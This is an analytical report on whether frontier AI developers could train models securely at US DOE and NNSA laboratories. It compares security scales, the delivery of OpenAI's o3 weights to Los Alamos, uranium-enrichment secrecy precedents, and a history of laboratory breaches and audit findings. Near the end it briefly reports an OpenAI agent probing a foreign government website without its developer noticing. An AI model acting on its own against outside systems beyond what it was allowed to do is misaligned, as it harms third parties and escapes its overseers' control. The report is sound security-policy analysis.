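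The laboratory first expected both to be operating in 2027, if Congress provided the money. The National Nuclear Security Administration's *NNSA, LANL Codesign Next-Gen Supercomputers with Tech Partners* (2026) gives 2027 and 2028 for their full deployment. The first server with the new processors was due to arrive for testing in summer 2026.

A permanent open machine next to the classified one should make outside researchers less likely to lose their computer when the government needs it for secret work. It may also help AI projects, since a team could test its software on Vision before running it on Mission.

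Both machines will be "multi-tenant", meaning several groups can use them at once. Mission's users will all have clearances, but they won't all have a need to know about one another's work, so software will have to keep projects apart inside the classified machine too. A company training there would still share the machine with other users, though they would be much better vetted than Frontier's.

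### How the levels compare with RAND's

An AI developer mainly wants to know who could steal its weights, which DOE's grades don't show. In 2024 Sella Nevo and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, proposed a scale for this in *Securing AI Model Weights*. The scale has five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each defined by the strongest kind of attacker that a system at that level can probably defeat.

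SL1 is enough against amateurs, and SL2 against individual professionals looking for an easy target. SL3 should stop criminal gangs and insiders. SL4 should withstand ordinary operations by the most capable states, which Nevo and colleagues describe as roughly 100 people working for a year with $10 million. SL5 should withstand those states' highest-priority operations, with perhaps 1,000 experts working for several years with $1 billion.

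DOE's scale is based on the harm a breach would cause and RAND's on how capable the attacker is, so no formula converts one into the other. The last row of the table is an estimate based on the controls described above, not a rating by RAND or DOE.

| | DOE Moderate on Frontier | CITADEL on Frontier | NNSA's classified machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may log in | Approved users, including many foreign nationals | Approved members of each protected project | People with a clearance and a need to know |
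| Network | The internet, with a one-time code | Normally approved internet addresses only | Separate classified networks |
| Most sensitive data allowed | Proprietary and most export-controlled data | Health records, personal information, ITAR data | Classified information, including Restricted Data |
| Who checks | The laboratory and DOE | The laboratory, DOE and an outside accreditor | The laboratory and federal officials |
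| Plausible RAND level | SL2 | SL2 to SL3 | SL4 against outsiders |

Ordinary Moderate should reach SL2, because one-time codes, identity checks and regular monitoring would defeat most opportunistic hackers. It seems to fall short of SL3, because a gang could spend months looking for a flaw in a machine that has many users and takes time to repair, and an administrator could copy the weights.

CITADEL closes several of the gang's routes by cutting the nodes off from the internet and giving them separate storage. Insiders are again the weak point. A developer could get closer to SL3 if the laboratory also limited how many administrators could read the developer's files and required two of them to approve any large transfer. The developer would have to negotiate these additions to CITADEL.

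The case for the classified machines is much stronger. NNSA designed their protection with foreign intelligence services in mind, and it includes the isolated networks that Nevo and colleagues recommend for SL5, the highest security level. Nevo and colleagues also thought that no developer could yet reach SL5 and that doing so would probably require help from the national security community. Advocates of training at DOE sites can fairly cite this.

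But SL5 also includes measures designed around AI models, such as strict limits on how fast data can leave the system and special hardware that lets people use the weights without being able to copy them. A weapons laboratory that can protect warhead designs doesn't necessarily have these. Even an SL4 system is supposed to be able to stop insiders, but some of the laboratories' best-known security failures involved people with clearances.

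A developer also has to protect every copy of its weights equally well. If it trained a model inside Los Alamos and then sent the weights to ordinary data centres to serve its customers, a foreign state could attack the data centres instead.

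## Company-owned models and technology inside classified facilities

Some companies have already placed valuable secrets of their own under the government's security rules for classified work. OpenAI delivered a finished AI model to Los Alamos, and two uranium enrichment companies developed their technology under nuclear secrecy. None of them bought time on a classified supercomputer to make its own product. Such a contract may exist, since it could itself be secret, but it would be hard to arrange.

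The proprietary user agreement doesn't allow classified information, and unlike Lux, El Capitan isn't open to paying users. A Strategic Partnership Project can cover classified work, but the customer is normally another federal agency that needs such work done. The weapons programme also has plenty of uses for the machines. The head of NNSA writes in *This Is Not Your Father's Nuclear Flight Test Vehicle*, published in War on the Rocks, that the weapons laboratories are connecting AI supercomputers to improve warhead designs, find new materials and speed up production. His example is Aires Tide, a test vehicle that scientists developed with generative AI and 3D printing to measure the conditions a weapon would meet on the way to its target. A company's training run would have to displace some of this work.

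### How OpenAI's model reached Los Alamos

OpenAI announced its agreement with the laboratories in *Strengthening America’s AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories* (30 January 2025). OpenAI and Microsoft would install o1 or another o-series model on Venado, the Los Alamos supercomputer. The o-series models are reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before they answer. Scientists at Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia would share the model, and Los Alamos already planned to move Venado to a classified network.

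According to an OpenAI timeline, the company and Los Alamos had already started in July 2024 to study how scientists could use AI safely in biology laboratories. Axios' *OpenAI to provide its models to Los Alamos, other national labs* (2025) describes the deal as part of OpenAI's effort to work with the Trump administration, which had taken office ten days earlier.

Joshua Keating described the delivery in Vox's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer*, after visiting the laboratory in January 2026. In May 2025, an OpenAI representative arrived with armed guards and locked metal briefcases containing the weights of o3, a model OpenAI had released the month before. Carrying the weights by hand kept them off the internet and let the guards watch the cases the whole way. Keating doesn't say whether OpenAI encrypted the files or how many of the laboratory's administrators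 can now read them.

The date Venado changed networks is uncertain. Vox puts the move in August, while NNSA (2025), in an announcement on 28 August, says only that it happened "earlier this year". If Vox is right, the weights arrived under armed guard and then spent about three months on a machine that scientists were still using for unclassified research. We don't know whether Los Alamos had extra protection for them during that time.

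By the end of August, o3 was running on the classified network. The machine it runs on has 2,560 Nvidia chips that combine an ordinary processor with a GPU, and 920 without GPUs (Los Alamos National Laboratory, 2025). Scientists at the three weapons laboratories use the model from their desktop computers, much as other people use ChatGPT. The laboratory's planned uses include studying how plutonium ages and finding safeguards against biological threats. Gary Grider, who runs high-performance computing at Los Alamos, told Vox that he was surprised by "how fast people became dependent on it".

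OpenAI promised that its researchers with security clearances would review the uses of the model and advise on safety. This gives the company some influence over nuclear work, but much less than over its ordinary customers. OpenAI can monitor customers who use its servers and cut off their access, but it presumably can't do either from outside when the model is on a closed government network.

### What Venado does with the weights

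NNSA and Los Alamos have announced only inference with o3 on Venado. An Nvidia executive quoted in the announcement called the machine a "frontier AI factory", but the announced work uses an existing model to produce answers and does not train new frontier models.

Vox describes the data from more than 1,000 past American nuclear tests as "training data for artificial intelligence", but doesn't say that anyone is training o3 on it. Los Alamos may well train specialised models on this data. If the laboratory trained o3 on it, the new weights could contain Restricted Data, and OpenAI would probably be unable to take them back to its own facilities.

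The classified network here is meant to protect the scientists' questions and data, whereas advocates of training at the laboratories want such a network to protect model weights. Weapons scientists can't type nuclear secrets into a public chatbot, so the government needed a copy of the model on its own classified network. That network also protects this copy of the weights, but not the copies in OpenAI's data centres.

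Even so, Venado is good evidence that a leading developer was willing to hand one of its best current models to a weapons laboratory, and that the laboratory could install it on a classified machine within months. Before 2025, a sceptic could have doubted both. The case provides almost no evidence about training.

The move to the classified network cut off several open research projects, which Vox calls a big reason for building Mission and Vision. In August 2025, Los Alamos National Laboratory expected to have another AI machine for basic science in 2026. Under the National Nuclear Security Administration's current schedule, neither Mission nor Vision will be fully deployed by then, so some scientists on those projects may wait a long time for a replacement.

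An isolated model also goes out of date. OpenAI has released newer models since o3, but to install one on Venado, someone has to bring in the new weights and the laboratory has to approve them. This is a nuisance for inference but would be a much bigger problem for training, because a research team constantly changes its code and data.

### What OpenAI has agreed to since

In December 2025, OpenAI signed one of the Genesis Mission's memoranda of understanding with DOE. OpenAI's *Deepening our collaboration with the U.S. Department of Energy* (2025) gives fusion energy as an example of possible joint work. The memorandum doesn't commit either side to training a model at a laboratory. Los Alamos was still using Venado in August 2026, when a factsheet listed the machine among the laboratory's main strengths in AI (Los Alamos National Laboratory, 2026).

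OpenAI chose a different arrangement for the Pentagon's classified networks. According to Outlook Business' *OpenAI Signs AI Deal with Pentagon, Secures 'Safety Stack' that Anthropic Couldn't* (2026), the company will provide its models only through the cloud, run its own safety systems and keep cleared employees involved. This lets it update its filters and check how the Pentagon uses the models.

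A developer has good reasons to prefer the Pentagon arrangement, which gives it more control over the weights and their use and lets it replace an old model without delivering the new weights by hand. If other developers follow this arrangement, it may remain unusual for a laboratory to receive the weights and run them on its own machine.

### Anthropic's work with NNSA

In Anthropic's best-known project with NNSA, the agency's specialists began testing Claude, Anthropic's AI model, in a Top Secret environment in 2024 to find out whether it could help someone build a nuclear weapon. Anthropic's staff couldn't judge that well on their own, because the facts that would make an answer dangerous are often classified.

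In August 2025, Anthropic announced a classifier, a program that tells worrying conversations about nuclear technology from harmless ones. Anthropic built it using a list of warning signs from NNSA, written so that the company's staff could see it, and reported that the classifier was about 96 per cent accurate in early tests. This let Anthropic benefit from the government's secret knowledge without learning the secrets or moving its training to a laboratory.

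Most other uses of companies' models at the weapons laboratories need less secrecy than Venado provides. In July 2025, Anthropic said that Livermore would offer Claude to about 10,000 employees. Sandia introduced its own chat tool in May 2024 for asking "sensitive unclassified questions" (Sandia National Laboratories, 2025). Reports that a weapons laboratory uses a company's model may therefore refer to an ordinary office tool.

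Government agencies have also used an Anthropic model to look for weaknesses in classified computers. An official confirmed this in the Associated Press's *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (2026). Senator Mark Warner, citing the head of the National Security Agency, had said the model broke into "almost all" of the government's classified systems within hours.

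That is alarming if classified networks are supposed to protect AI models from theft, but it's hard to know how much weight to give it. It's unclear from Warner's remark whether NNSA's networks were among the systems. It's also unclear whether the testers started inside the systems, which would have put them past the main defence of an isolated network.

### Amazon's cloud for nuclear secrets

A company can also supply the classified system itself. On 30 June 2026, NNSA (2026) announced a cloud for Secret/Restricted Data that it established with Amazon Web Services. Secret is the middle of the three American classification levels, below Top Secret. NNSA describes this as the first cloud with "enterprise authorization" for such data, which seems to mean that NNSA sites can use it under a single approval.

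The cloud will connect the laboratories with the plants that make weapon parts and give them shared tools for engineering, simulation and data analysis. It will also run NNSA's first work under the Genesis Mission.

Advocates of private data centres on DOE land can reasonably cite this case. NNSA trusts information about nuclear weapons to a system that a commercial cloud company helped to build, so strong protection doesn't always require a traditional government supercomputer. But Amazon is working as a supplier, the users are the weapons programme's own staff, and the secrets belong to the government. The announcement omits the number of AI chips in the cloud. A developer could perhaps pay for a private system built to the same standard, but the government would have to approve it and keep inspecting it, and there would be little point if the developer's uncleared employees still had to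 log in.

### USEC and the American centrifuge

The history of uranium enrichment shows what happens when the secret technology is a company's main business. Natural uranium contains less than 1 per cent uranium-235, the form that most reactors and uranium bombs need. A gas centrifuge spins uranium gas very fast. The slightly heavier uranium-238 moves outwards, and the operator draws off gas richer in uranium-235. Centrifuges that enrich uranium for reactors can also enrich it for bombs, so the government treats the design of its centrifuges as Restricted Data.

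USEC began as a government corporation, and the government sold it to private investors in 1998. Its old enrichment plants used enormous amounts of electricity. DOE had spent years developing a better method, the centrifuge, but cancelled the programme in 1985. USEC wanted to revive the programme and planned to sell the enriched uranium. In the early 2000s it paid for research under a CRADA with Oak Ridge National Laboratory, which had the old designs and people who understood them.

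DOE owned the original technology. USEC could own improvements to it, but these were of little use without DOE's permission to use the original. A 2002 agreement also required the company to meet deadlines, and if it missed them, DOE could demand that it return its rights to the technology. In 2006, DOE granted USEC a licence in return for royalties on the future plant's sales.

Only people with clearances could work on the secret parts of the machine, and suppliers of those parts needed approval too. USEC also had to limit foreign influence over the company. Still, in 2010 the Japanese company Toshiba and the American firm Babcock & Wilcox agreed to invest up to $200 million in USEC in stages. They invested the first $75 million, but the next stage depended on progress towards a $2 billion government loan guarantee that USEC never received.

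DOE paid for most of a demonstration programme from 2012 and took ownership of the machines in return. USEC filed for bankruptcy in March 2014 and emerged later that year as Centrus. The project had suffered from rising costs, technical problems and a fall in demand for nuclear fuel after the Fukushima accident in 2011. Secrecy probably made it harder to find partners and money, but it doesn't look like the main reason for the failure.

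The government preserved the technology when the old company disappeared because it wanted an American enrichment method it could use for military purposes. Suppliers of foreign technology usually forbid military use. DOE kept paying for centrifuge work, which Oak Ridge led for a time, and in 2023 Centrus began enriching uranium for advanced reactors under a DOE contract.

USEC's case suggests that a government may rescue a secret technology it needs, which could encourage an AI developer. But USEC's investors lost most of their money, and the company came to depend on a single public customer that also controlled its technology. A developer that trained its models in a classified facility could end up in a similar position if the government became the only organisation able to host them.

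### SILEX, a private process that became a state secret

USEC knew from the start that it was working with government secrets. In contrast, Michael Goldsworthy and Horst Struve developed SILEX, a way to enrich uranium with lasers, for a private Australian company, Silex Systems, in Sydney in the 1990s. The lasers excite molecules containing uranium-235 more than those containing uranium-238, which makes it possible to separate the two.

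USEC bought a licence to the process in 1996, which brought it to the attention of the American government. Officials worried that other countries might use it to make bomb material in a small building that would be hard to detect. In 1999 the United States and Australia signed an agreement on sharing the technology, and in 2001 both governments classified it. In America it became Restricted Data, a rare example of the government applying that category to privately owned technology.

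Silex Systems still owned the process and could license it, but the two governments now decided who could learn how it worked. The company could hire only people whom one of the governments would clear. Its shareholders couldn't examine the process they partly owned, and an outside engineer needed permission to check it for them. The 1999 agreement was very valuable to the company because without it, American secrecy law might have prevented the Australian inventors from working with their own licensee.

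USEC dropped the process in 2003 to concentrate on centrifuges. General Electric took over the licence in 2006, moved development to North Carolina, and later brought in Hitachi of Japan and Cameco of Canada as partners. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission licensed a full-sized plant in 2012, but demand for enrichment was weak and nobody built it. GE and Hitachi decided to leave in 2016, but Silex Systems and Cameco did not finish buying their share until January 2021. The purchase required approval from the American government.

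The remaining partners applied in 2025 to build a plant in Kentucky, so neither foreign ownership nor secrecy has ended the project. But after about three decades, SILEX still has no commercial plant, and each change of partner has needed a government's consent as well as a buyer. Enrichment companies can survive such delays because their technology stays useful for decades, whereas a leading AI model may have competitors within months.

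### Selling the product and keeping the machine secret

Classifying a technology doesn't necessarily prevent a company from selling the technology's output to foreigners. A centrifuge plant can ship enriched uranium abroad under export licences without the buyer learning how the centrifuges work. AI developers do something similar when they sell a model's answers and keep the weights. In principle, the weights could be classified while millions of people paid to use the model.

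In practice, the comparison fails when it comes to delivering the product. Uranium leaves the plant in a steel cylinder that guards can inspect, but a model has to receive and answer a constant stream of questions over a network, and classified networks are isolated to prevent such traffic. The developer would have to move the weights to a data centre outside the facility or persuade the government to allow a connection it has forbidden for decades.

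Staffing would also be difficult. USEC could recruit from an American nuclear industry in which many people already had clearances. AI developers employ researchers from all over the world, and some of the best would be unable to get a clearance or unwilling to accept its restrictions. A company could keep them on other projects, but it probably most wants them to work on its most advanced model.

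Even restricting who can use a model, without classifying it, can disrupt a company's business. In June 2026, according to the Associated Press, the administration ordered Anthropic to prevent foreign nationals from using two of its latest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic said the government's concern didn't justify the order, but complied by turning both models off for all its customers, including Americans. More than 100 cybersecurity specialists and executives asked the government to withdraw the order.

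The government might also be able to classify a developer's model against its will. SILEX shows that it can classify nuclear technology even when a private company owns it. Princeton CITP's *AI “Born Secret”?* applies the same law to AI and suggests that a model's weights might be secret from the moment they encode nuclear information, if the public can retrieve it. If the developer keeps the weights and can stop the model from revealing such information, perhaps only the dangerous answers would be secret. That distinction did not help Silex Systems, because its whole process was sensitive.

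US rules normally allow officials to classify information unrelated to nuclear technology only if the government owns it, controls it or had it produced. Those rules usually do not cover a commercial model in a private data centre. If a company trained the model on a government computer in a classified facility, officials could more easily argue that the government controlled the weights. Before training began, the developer would therefore want a written agreement that the weights would be unclassified and that it could take them out of the facility.

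## Security failures and audit findings at the laboratories

Most of the known cases in which a DOE laboratory lost control of classified information were the fault of someone who worked there. Hackers have also broken in over the internet, but officials have disclosed break-ins only to office networks and other unclassified systems. An AI developer would therefore face different dangers on Frontier and on a classified machine.

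### Wen Ho Lee and the review of 1999

The laboratories' worst known loss came in 1945, when Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, gave the Soviet Union the design of the plutonium bomb. He did not confess until 1950.

The best-known later case began in the 1990s, when American officials suspected that China had obtained secret details of the W88, a warhead for submarine missiles. Investigators focused on Wen Ho Lee, a Taiwanese-born American citizen who worked on weapons software at Los Alamos. They never proved that he had given China anything. But in 1999 they discovered that he had copied large amounts of classified weapons software to an unclassified network and then to portable tapes. He had started in 1993, about six years before anyone noticed.

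Prosecutors charged Lee with 59 counts over his handling of the files. Many of the counts alleged that he had meant to harm the United States or help another nation, but prosecutors did not charge him with passing secrets to a foreign country. Several tapes were missing, and Lee said he had destroyed them. In September 2000 he pleaded guilty to one count of unlawfully keeping national defence information, and prosecutors dropped the other 58.

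By then Lee had spent nine months in jail, mostly in solitary confinement. Judge James Parker apologised to him for this and said that the officials responsible had "embarrassed our entire nation", but Lee had still admitted a serious breach. The case shows that a cleared employee could copy some of the laboratory's most valuable software for years without anyone stopping him, though it reveals little about Chinese espionage.

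In March 1999, President Clinton asked the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board to review the history of security at the weapons laboratories. In the foreword to the board's report, *Science at Its Best, Security at Its Worst* (1999), its Special Investigative Panel wrote that DOE had for two decades embodied "science at its best and security of secrets at its worst". The board also found that DOE's effort to catch foreign spies had been "grossly underfunded" in the late 1980s and mid-1990s, and repeated an earlier complaint that staff rarely faced consequences for ignoring security rules.

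The panel had no authority to decide whether particular acts of espionage had happened, so its report is not evidence against Lee. But in an assessment included in the report's appendix, American intelligence agencies concluded that China had obtained classified information about American warheads through espionage, though they could not determine how much this had helped China.

Congress responded to the scandal by creating NNSA, a partly independent agency within DOE. The panel had endorsed this idea, according to the Heritage Foundation's *Improving Security at the Department of Energy's Weapons Labs*. DOE also set up a single chain of command for security. Route Fifty's *Energy confronts the human side of security issue* (2000) reported that responsibility had often depended on which office was paying for the work.

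### Missing disks and papers at Los Alamos

In May 2000, staff at Los Alamos found that two hard drives containing nuclear secrets were missing from a vault, and they took about three weeks to tell DOE. The drives turned up behind a photocopier in June. Investigators found no evidence of espionage, but nobody could establish where the drives had been. The panel's chairman complained that DOE had done little to act on his report from the previous year, according to Nextgov's *DOE ignored year-old security report* (2000).

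Strict security also had drawbacks. In *Science and Security at Risk*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, the head of a commission that DOE set up that autumn wrote that he had expected to deal mainly with the breaches and the department's "harsh response", but came to think that the quality of the laboratories' science was in danger.

Four years later, Los Alamos reported two more disks missing. The director stopped nearly all work at the laboratory in July 2004, and some of it did not resume until early 2005. Investigators eventually concluded that staff had entered the disks in the inventory and issued bar codes for them, but had never made them. Estimates of the shutdown's cost ranged from about $120 million to $370 million. The laboratory had lost no secrets in this case, but its records were so poor that it took months to find that out.

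In October 2006, police who went to a home in Los Alamos on an unrelated matter found hundreds of pages of classified material, on paper and on a portable drive. A former employee of a subcontractor had taken the material home from her job scanning old documents. She pleaded guilty to a misdemeanour, and there is no public evidence that she gave the material to anyone. DOE proposed fines of $3.3 million for the laboratory's old and new contractors, and the head of NNSA had to resign.

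Los Alamos afterwards got rid of many of its removable disks and moved much of its classified work to computers without drives. These changes would also make it harder to steal an AI model, since one portable drive can hold all the weights, but they would not help much against an administrator who was allowed to copy files.

### Break-ins over the internet

In April 2011, about 530 employees at Oak Ridge received a malicious email that seemed to come from human resources. According to The Hacker News' *A top United States federal lab was the victim of a "silent" cyberattack* (2011), 57 clicked on the link, but only two machines became infected. Administrators saw data leaving a server on 11 April and cleaned up the infection. Four days later, other infected servers became active, and the laboratory cut itself off from the internet. eWeek reported that it was still disconnected ten days later.

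Oak Ridge National Laboratory's deputy director said the attackers had taken only a "few megabytes" but did not say what the data was. *Oak Ridge National Laboratory Breached by Phishing Email, IE Exploit* (Rashid, 2011) reports that other DOE laboratories sent experts to help decrypt the stolen data, which suggests that Oak Ridge did not yet know exactly what it had lost. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Compromise of Oak Ridge National Laboratory* gives a much larger figure, about one gigabyte, and lists China as the suspected sponsor. Attackers had also breached the laboratory by email in 2007, when they used a malicious attachment to steal data that included the Social Security numbers of about 12,000 people.

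Oak Ridge administrators deserve credit for noticing such a small leak in 2011. Two terabytes of model weights would be about 2,000 times the higher estimate of its size. But supercomputer users routinely move terabytes of data, so a large transfer from Frontier might look less suspicious than a small one from an office server.

The SolarWinds attackers went unnoticed for much longer. They hid malicious code in an update from SolarWinds, which sells network-management software to government agencies and businesses. Newser reported that they were believed to have had access from March 2020, and the intrusion became public only that December, after a private security company discovered it. E&E News' *‘This is bad.’ Hacking chaos engulfs FERC, DOE, Microsoft* relayed reports that the attackers had reached Sandia and Los Alamos. The American Nuclear Society's *NNSA reportedly hacked as part of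 “extensive espionage operation”* also lists the NNSA office that transports nuclear materials.

DOE said in its *DOE Update on Cyber Incident Related to Solar Winds Compromise* (2020) that the malicious software was on "business networks only" and had not affected the department's essential national security functions. This was an early finding, made on 18 December while the investigation was still under way. It is plausible because classified networks are separate, but it does not cover what the attackers read on the business networks in the previous nine months.

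In July 2025, hackers used a flaw in SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing software, to attack hundreds of organisations, including NNSA. *Chinese hackers breach NNSA software, Microsoft says* (Salem, 2025) reports that Microsoft named three Chinese groups and dated the first attacks to 7 July. In a statement reproduced in Windows Central's *US agency overseeing nuclear weapons breached in Microsoft SharePoint attack*, DOE said that the attack began affecting it on 18 July and reached a "very small number of systems", partly because DOE makes heavy use of Microsoft's cloud service. Bloomberg Law's *Nuclear Weapons Agency Breached in Microsoft SharePoint Hack* (2025) cites an unnamed person who said that NNSA was not known to have lost sensitive or classified information.

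One of the sites affected was NNSA's plant in Kansas City, which makes most of the non-nuclear parts for American nuclear weapons. Two summaries of the same report by the trade publication CSO give different dates for the breach. ExecutiveBiz's *Foreign Hackers Exploit SharePoint Flaws to Breach US Nuclear Weapons Plant* dates it to 18 July, the day before Microsoft released its fixes, while Slashdot's *Foreign Hackers Breached a US Nuclear Weapons Plant Via SharePoint Flaws* dates it to August. If the later date is right, the plant had weeks to install the fixes and didn't. Slashdot's summary also does not establish whether the attackers were Chinese state hackers or Russian criminals.

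Laboratories rarely discuss their own mistakes, but the security chief of Idaho National Laboratory, which does nuclear energy research, did so at a conference in 2026. FedTech's *How Idaho National Laboratory Turned a Cyberattack Into a Zero-Trust Roadmap* (2026) gives his account of a break-in some years earlier, which investigators attributed to a group linked to China. His team noticed the intruders within 24 hours and took the affected systems offline in about 36 hours. But the laboratory had no complete list of the applications it had exposed to the internet, and one still had its default login details. Its security tools had issued alerts but could not respond to the threat, because staff had restricted them after users complained that the tools slowed everything down.

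A supercomputer centre could easily face the same pressure, because its users also care about speed. A developer would want to know whether the centre had ever turned off monitoring to make the machine run faster.

The attacks have continued in 2026. *New warnings that Russian operatives are targeting the emails of US nuclear scientists* (Lyngaas, 2026) describes a Russian campaign that had run for a year, in which hackers could take three months of a victim's email at once. The hackers were apparently interested in nuclear fusion, a field in which DOE laboratories do much of the American research. The public warnings did not name any laboratory as a victim, and DOE did not answer questions about the campaign.

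| Incident | Setting | Known loss | How long until someone noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Alamos, 1993–1999 | Classified system | Weapons software on tapes, some never recovered | About six years |
| Los Alamos, 2000 | Classified drives | Two drives, later recovered | Unknown |
| Los Alamos, 2006 | Classified documents | Hundreds of pages, later recovered | Until police found them by chance |
| Oak Ridge, 2011 | Office network | A few megabytes to one gigabyte | Days |
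| SolarWinds, 2020 | Office networks | Not disclosed | About nine months |
| SharePoint, 2025 | Document-sharing systems | No sensitive data known | Probably days |
| Idaho, year not given | Internet-facing applications | Not disclosed | Less than a day |

### What the auditors found

DOE's Inspector General, who audits the department independently, tests the security of its unclassified systems every year. The office's 2025 report, *The Department of Energy's Unclassified Cybersecurity Program*, covers fiscal year 2024 at 29 DOE locations, some of them under NNSA. The office withheld the locations' names, so we can't tell which results, if any, concern a laboratory with a large supercomputer.

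DOE began fiscal year 2024 with 63 open recommendations and closed 19 of them. The inspectors made another 79, of which DOE closed three, so 120 were open at the end of the year. The 44 remaining old recommendations and the 79 new ones made a total of 123, compared with 73 in 2022 and 65 in 2023. FCW's *Energy Department's cybersecurity program features critical weaknesses, report says* (2023) also gives a total of 73 for 2022, made up of 38 old recommendations and 35 new ones. The increase does not prove that security got worse, because the total also depends on which sites the inspectors visit and how closely they look.

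The ratings for defences against data theft matter most for AI. The accounting firm KPMG rated six sites on a five-point scale, where 4 counts as effective. Three sites scored 3, one scored 2, and two scored 1. Five of the six also scored below 4 for checking people's backgrounds before giving them access.

Other findings at individual sites were more specific:

- At one location, 58 of the 62 workstations tested had outdated software with serious known flaws.
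- At another, system administrators could read staff members' personnel security files, which they had no need to see.
- Inspectors found a system rated "high" under NIST's standards on which the site had reviewed only 18 per cent of the security controls.
- Four sites were still running 82 of their 101 systems under a version of the federal security standards that NIST had withdrawn in 2021.

Inspectors write reports to get problems fixed, so they give good results less space. In one review, the DOE Office of Inspector General did find that six sites routinely scanned for flaws and used firewalls to limit access. Results also varied widely between sites, with one scoring five for its management of security risks and another scoring two. A developer would therefore learn little from DOE's average and would need its host laboratory's own results, which DOE does not publish.

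The next year's public results contain less detail. The DOE Office of Inspector General's *Weaknesses Identified With the Department of Energy's Unclassified Cybersecurity Program* (2026) reports 33 findings for fiscal year 2025, including 13 repeated from earlier years, and makes 73 recommendations. Managers at two locations rejected nine of the recommendations. The office did not publish the status of the findings, so we don't know how many of the 120 recommendations left over from 2024 are still open.

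Two later reviews reached different conclusions. The DOE Office of Inspector General (2026) found that DOE had done what the federal Cybersecurity Act required and made no recommendations. But the DOE Office of Inspector General's *The Department of Energy's Cybersecurity and Information Technology Governance Program* (2026), published that May, made 11 recommendations. It found that DOE had no complete inventory of its information systems and that some of its contracts contained outdated security terms. Outdated terms matter because contractors run nearly all the laboratories, and a new federal rule may not bind them until DOE puts it in their contracts. In December 2025, the Inspector General had also warned that DOE lacked a department-wide framework for governing AI and cyber security, as MeriTalk reported.

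*Nuclear Weapons Cybersecurity* (2022), a report by the congressional auditor GAO, assessed whether NNSA and the seven contractors that run its weapons sites followed six basic practices for managing risk, such as assigning clear responsibilities and monitoring systems continuously. On ordinary computer systems, including those used for weapons design, NNSA fully followed four of the practices and the contractors fully followed three. On the computers that control factory equipment and buildings, NNSA fully followed none. Three of the seven contractors did not think they had to check their subcontractors' security.

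NNSA accepted all nine of GAO's recommendations and had carried them out by September 2024, a much better record than DOE's overall. However, GAO mostly accepted new plans, strategies and directives as proof of completion, so we know that NNSA now has the right rules but not how well they would work against an attacker. GAO's *Chief Information Officer Open Recommendations* lists another nine recommendations, addressed to DOE's chief information officer, that were open in May 2025. These cover technology purchasing and management as well as security.

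### Has anyone stolen a company's data from a supercomputer?

Neither officials nor reporters said that a paying company's data was stolen from a laboratory supercomputer in any of the incidents above. Rashid reports that the attackers at Oak Ridge in 2011 seem to have targeted business systems and left the supercomputers alone. Oak Ridge's computing centre recorded no break-ins in 2024.

Hackers have broken into the laboratories' shared research computers. In 1986 Clifford Stoll, who helped manage the computers at Berkeley, noticed a 75-cent error in the accounts for computer time. He traced it to a hacker in West Germany who was using the laboratory's machines to look for military secrets to sell to the KGB.

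In the cases described here, companies have used the laboratories' supercomputers for years without a known theft. This is weak evidence of security, partly because so few companies have relied on it. Paid, confidential work made up less than 5 per cent of Frontier's use in 2024 and may have made up none.

A record with no known thefts can prove little about the risk of theft. Suppose, hypothetically, that companies had run 20 confidential projects a year for ten years with no known thefts, and that every theft would have become public. A common statistical rule gives a rough upper limit on the risk, with 95 per cent confidence, by dividing three by the number of trials without a failure. For these 200 project-years, the limit is 1.5 per cent per project per year. If only one theft in ten became public, the limit would rise to 15 per cent.

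Many thefts would quite likely stay secret. A company might never notice that someone had copied its files, and the auditors found that several DOE sites kept poor records of activity on their systems. If the company did notice, it would have little reason to tell its customers or competitors. Companies listed on US stock exchanges must disclose cyber attacks that would matter to investors, but the loss of a few simulations often wouldn't. Federal agencies must report major incidents to Congress, but not necessarily to the public.

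Attackers also had less to gain from these companies than they would from an AI developer, since a stolen engine simulation is much less useful than a finished model. Foreign intelligence services may have ignored the companies' files on these machines because they had better targets. If so, the absence of thefts so far is very weak evidence that a frontier model would be safe there.

The lack of reported thefts is not evidence that thefts have happened either. The record is compatible with both very good and rather poor security, so a developer would need other evidence to tell which is true, such as the results of a recent test by skilled attackers.

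### The case for the laboratories

The laboratories' defenders can point out that foreign spies have wanted American weapon designs for eighty years and that few losses are known, though there may be others that were never discovered. No AI developer has protected anything against such determined enemies for nearly as long. A developer might also need to protect its secrets for much less time than a weapons laboratory does, since a warhead design stays sensitive for decades and the commercial value of a frontier model falls within a year or two.

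The government has also responded to failures. Wen Ho Lee's case and the 1999 review led to a new agency. Because of later scandals at Los Alamos, senior people lost their jobs and the laboratory removed many of the drives that people could use to carry secrets out. But several reforms came only after repeated warnings, which weakens this defence. For example, the disappearance of the hard drives came to light nearly a year after the review criticised security at Los Alamos.

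Comparing the laboratories' long list of published failures with the shorter lists from AI companies would be unfair, because an Inspector General, GAO and Congress look for the laboratories' mistakes, while AI developers have had no equivalent public auditors. In 2023, a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and stole details of its technology. The company told its employees but not the public, who learned about it from the New York Times more than a year later.

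The security claims that AI developers publish are modest. When Anthropic tightened its security in May 2025, it said the new measures did not aim to stop the most sophisticated insiders or attackers backed by the most capable states. A weapons laboratory's classified network is supposed to stop both, so the laboratories have an advantage here, although their record with insiders is mixed.

AI companies have also been slow to notice some incidents. CNN's *Rogue OpenAI agents targeted three separate US government websites* reports that an OpenAI agent probed an Australian government website in June 2026 and that the company learned of it only in August. This was a failure to control a model's behaviour, not a theft of weights, but it raises doubts about how closely OpenAI was monitoring its own systems. Detection at DOE and its laboratories has also been inconsistent. Idaho's staff noticed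 their intruders within a day, but DOE and its laboratories missed the SolarWinds attackers for about nine months.

The laboratories' unclassified machines compare least favourably with a developer's own data centre. There, the developer can hire its own guards and administrators, install fixes when it likes and admit no outside users. On Frontier it would give up much of that control, and the audits give no reason to assume that it would get better security in return. The developer would also bear most of the loss if the weights leaked, so it has a stronger financial reason than the laboratory contractor to protect them.

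## Whether the laboratories' machines could carry a frontier training run

A developer that accepted the laboratories' contracts and security would still need a machine big enough to train its model and free for long enough to finish. A training run is usually measured by the number of arithmetic operations it takes, since that number doesn't depend on which chips did the work. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the computing behind AI models, estimates that xAI used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train Grok 4, released in 2025, and that OpenAI used about 2 × 10²⁵ to train GPT-4, released in 2023.

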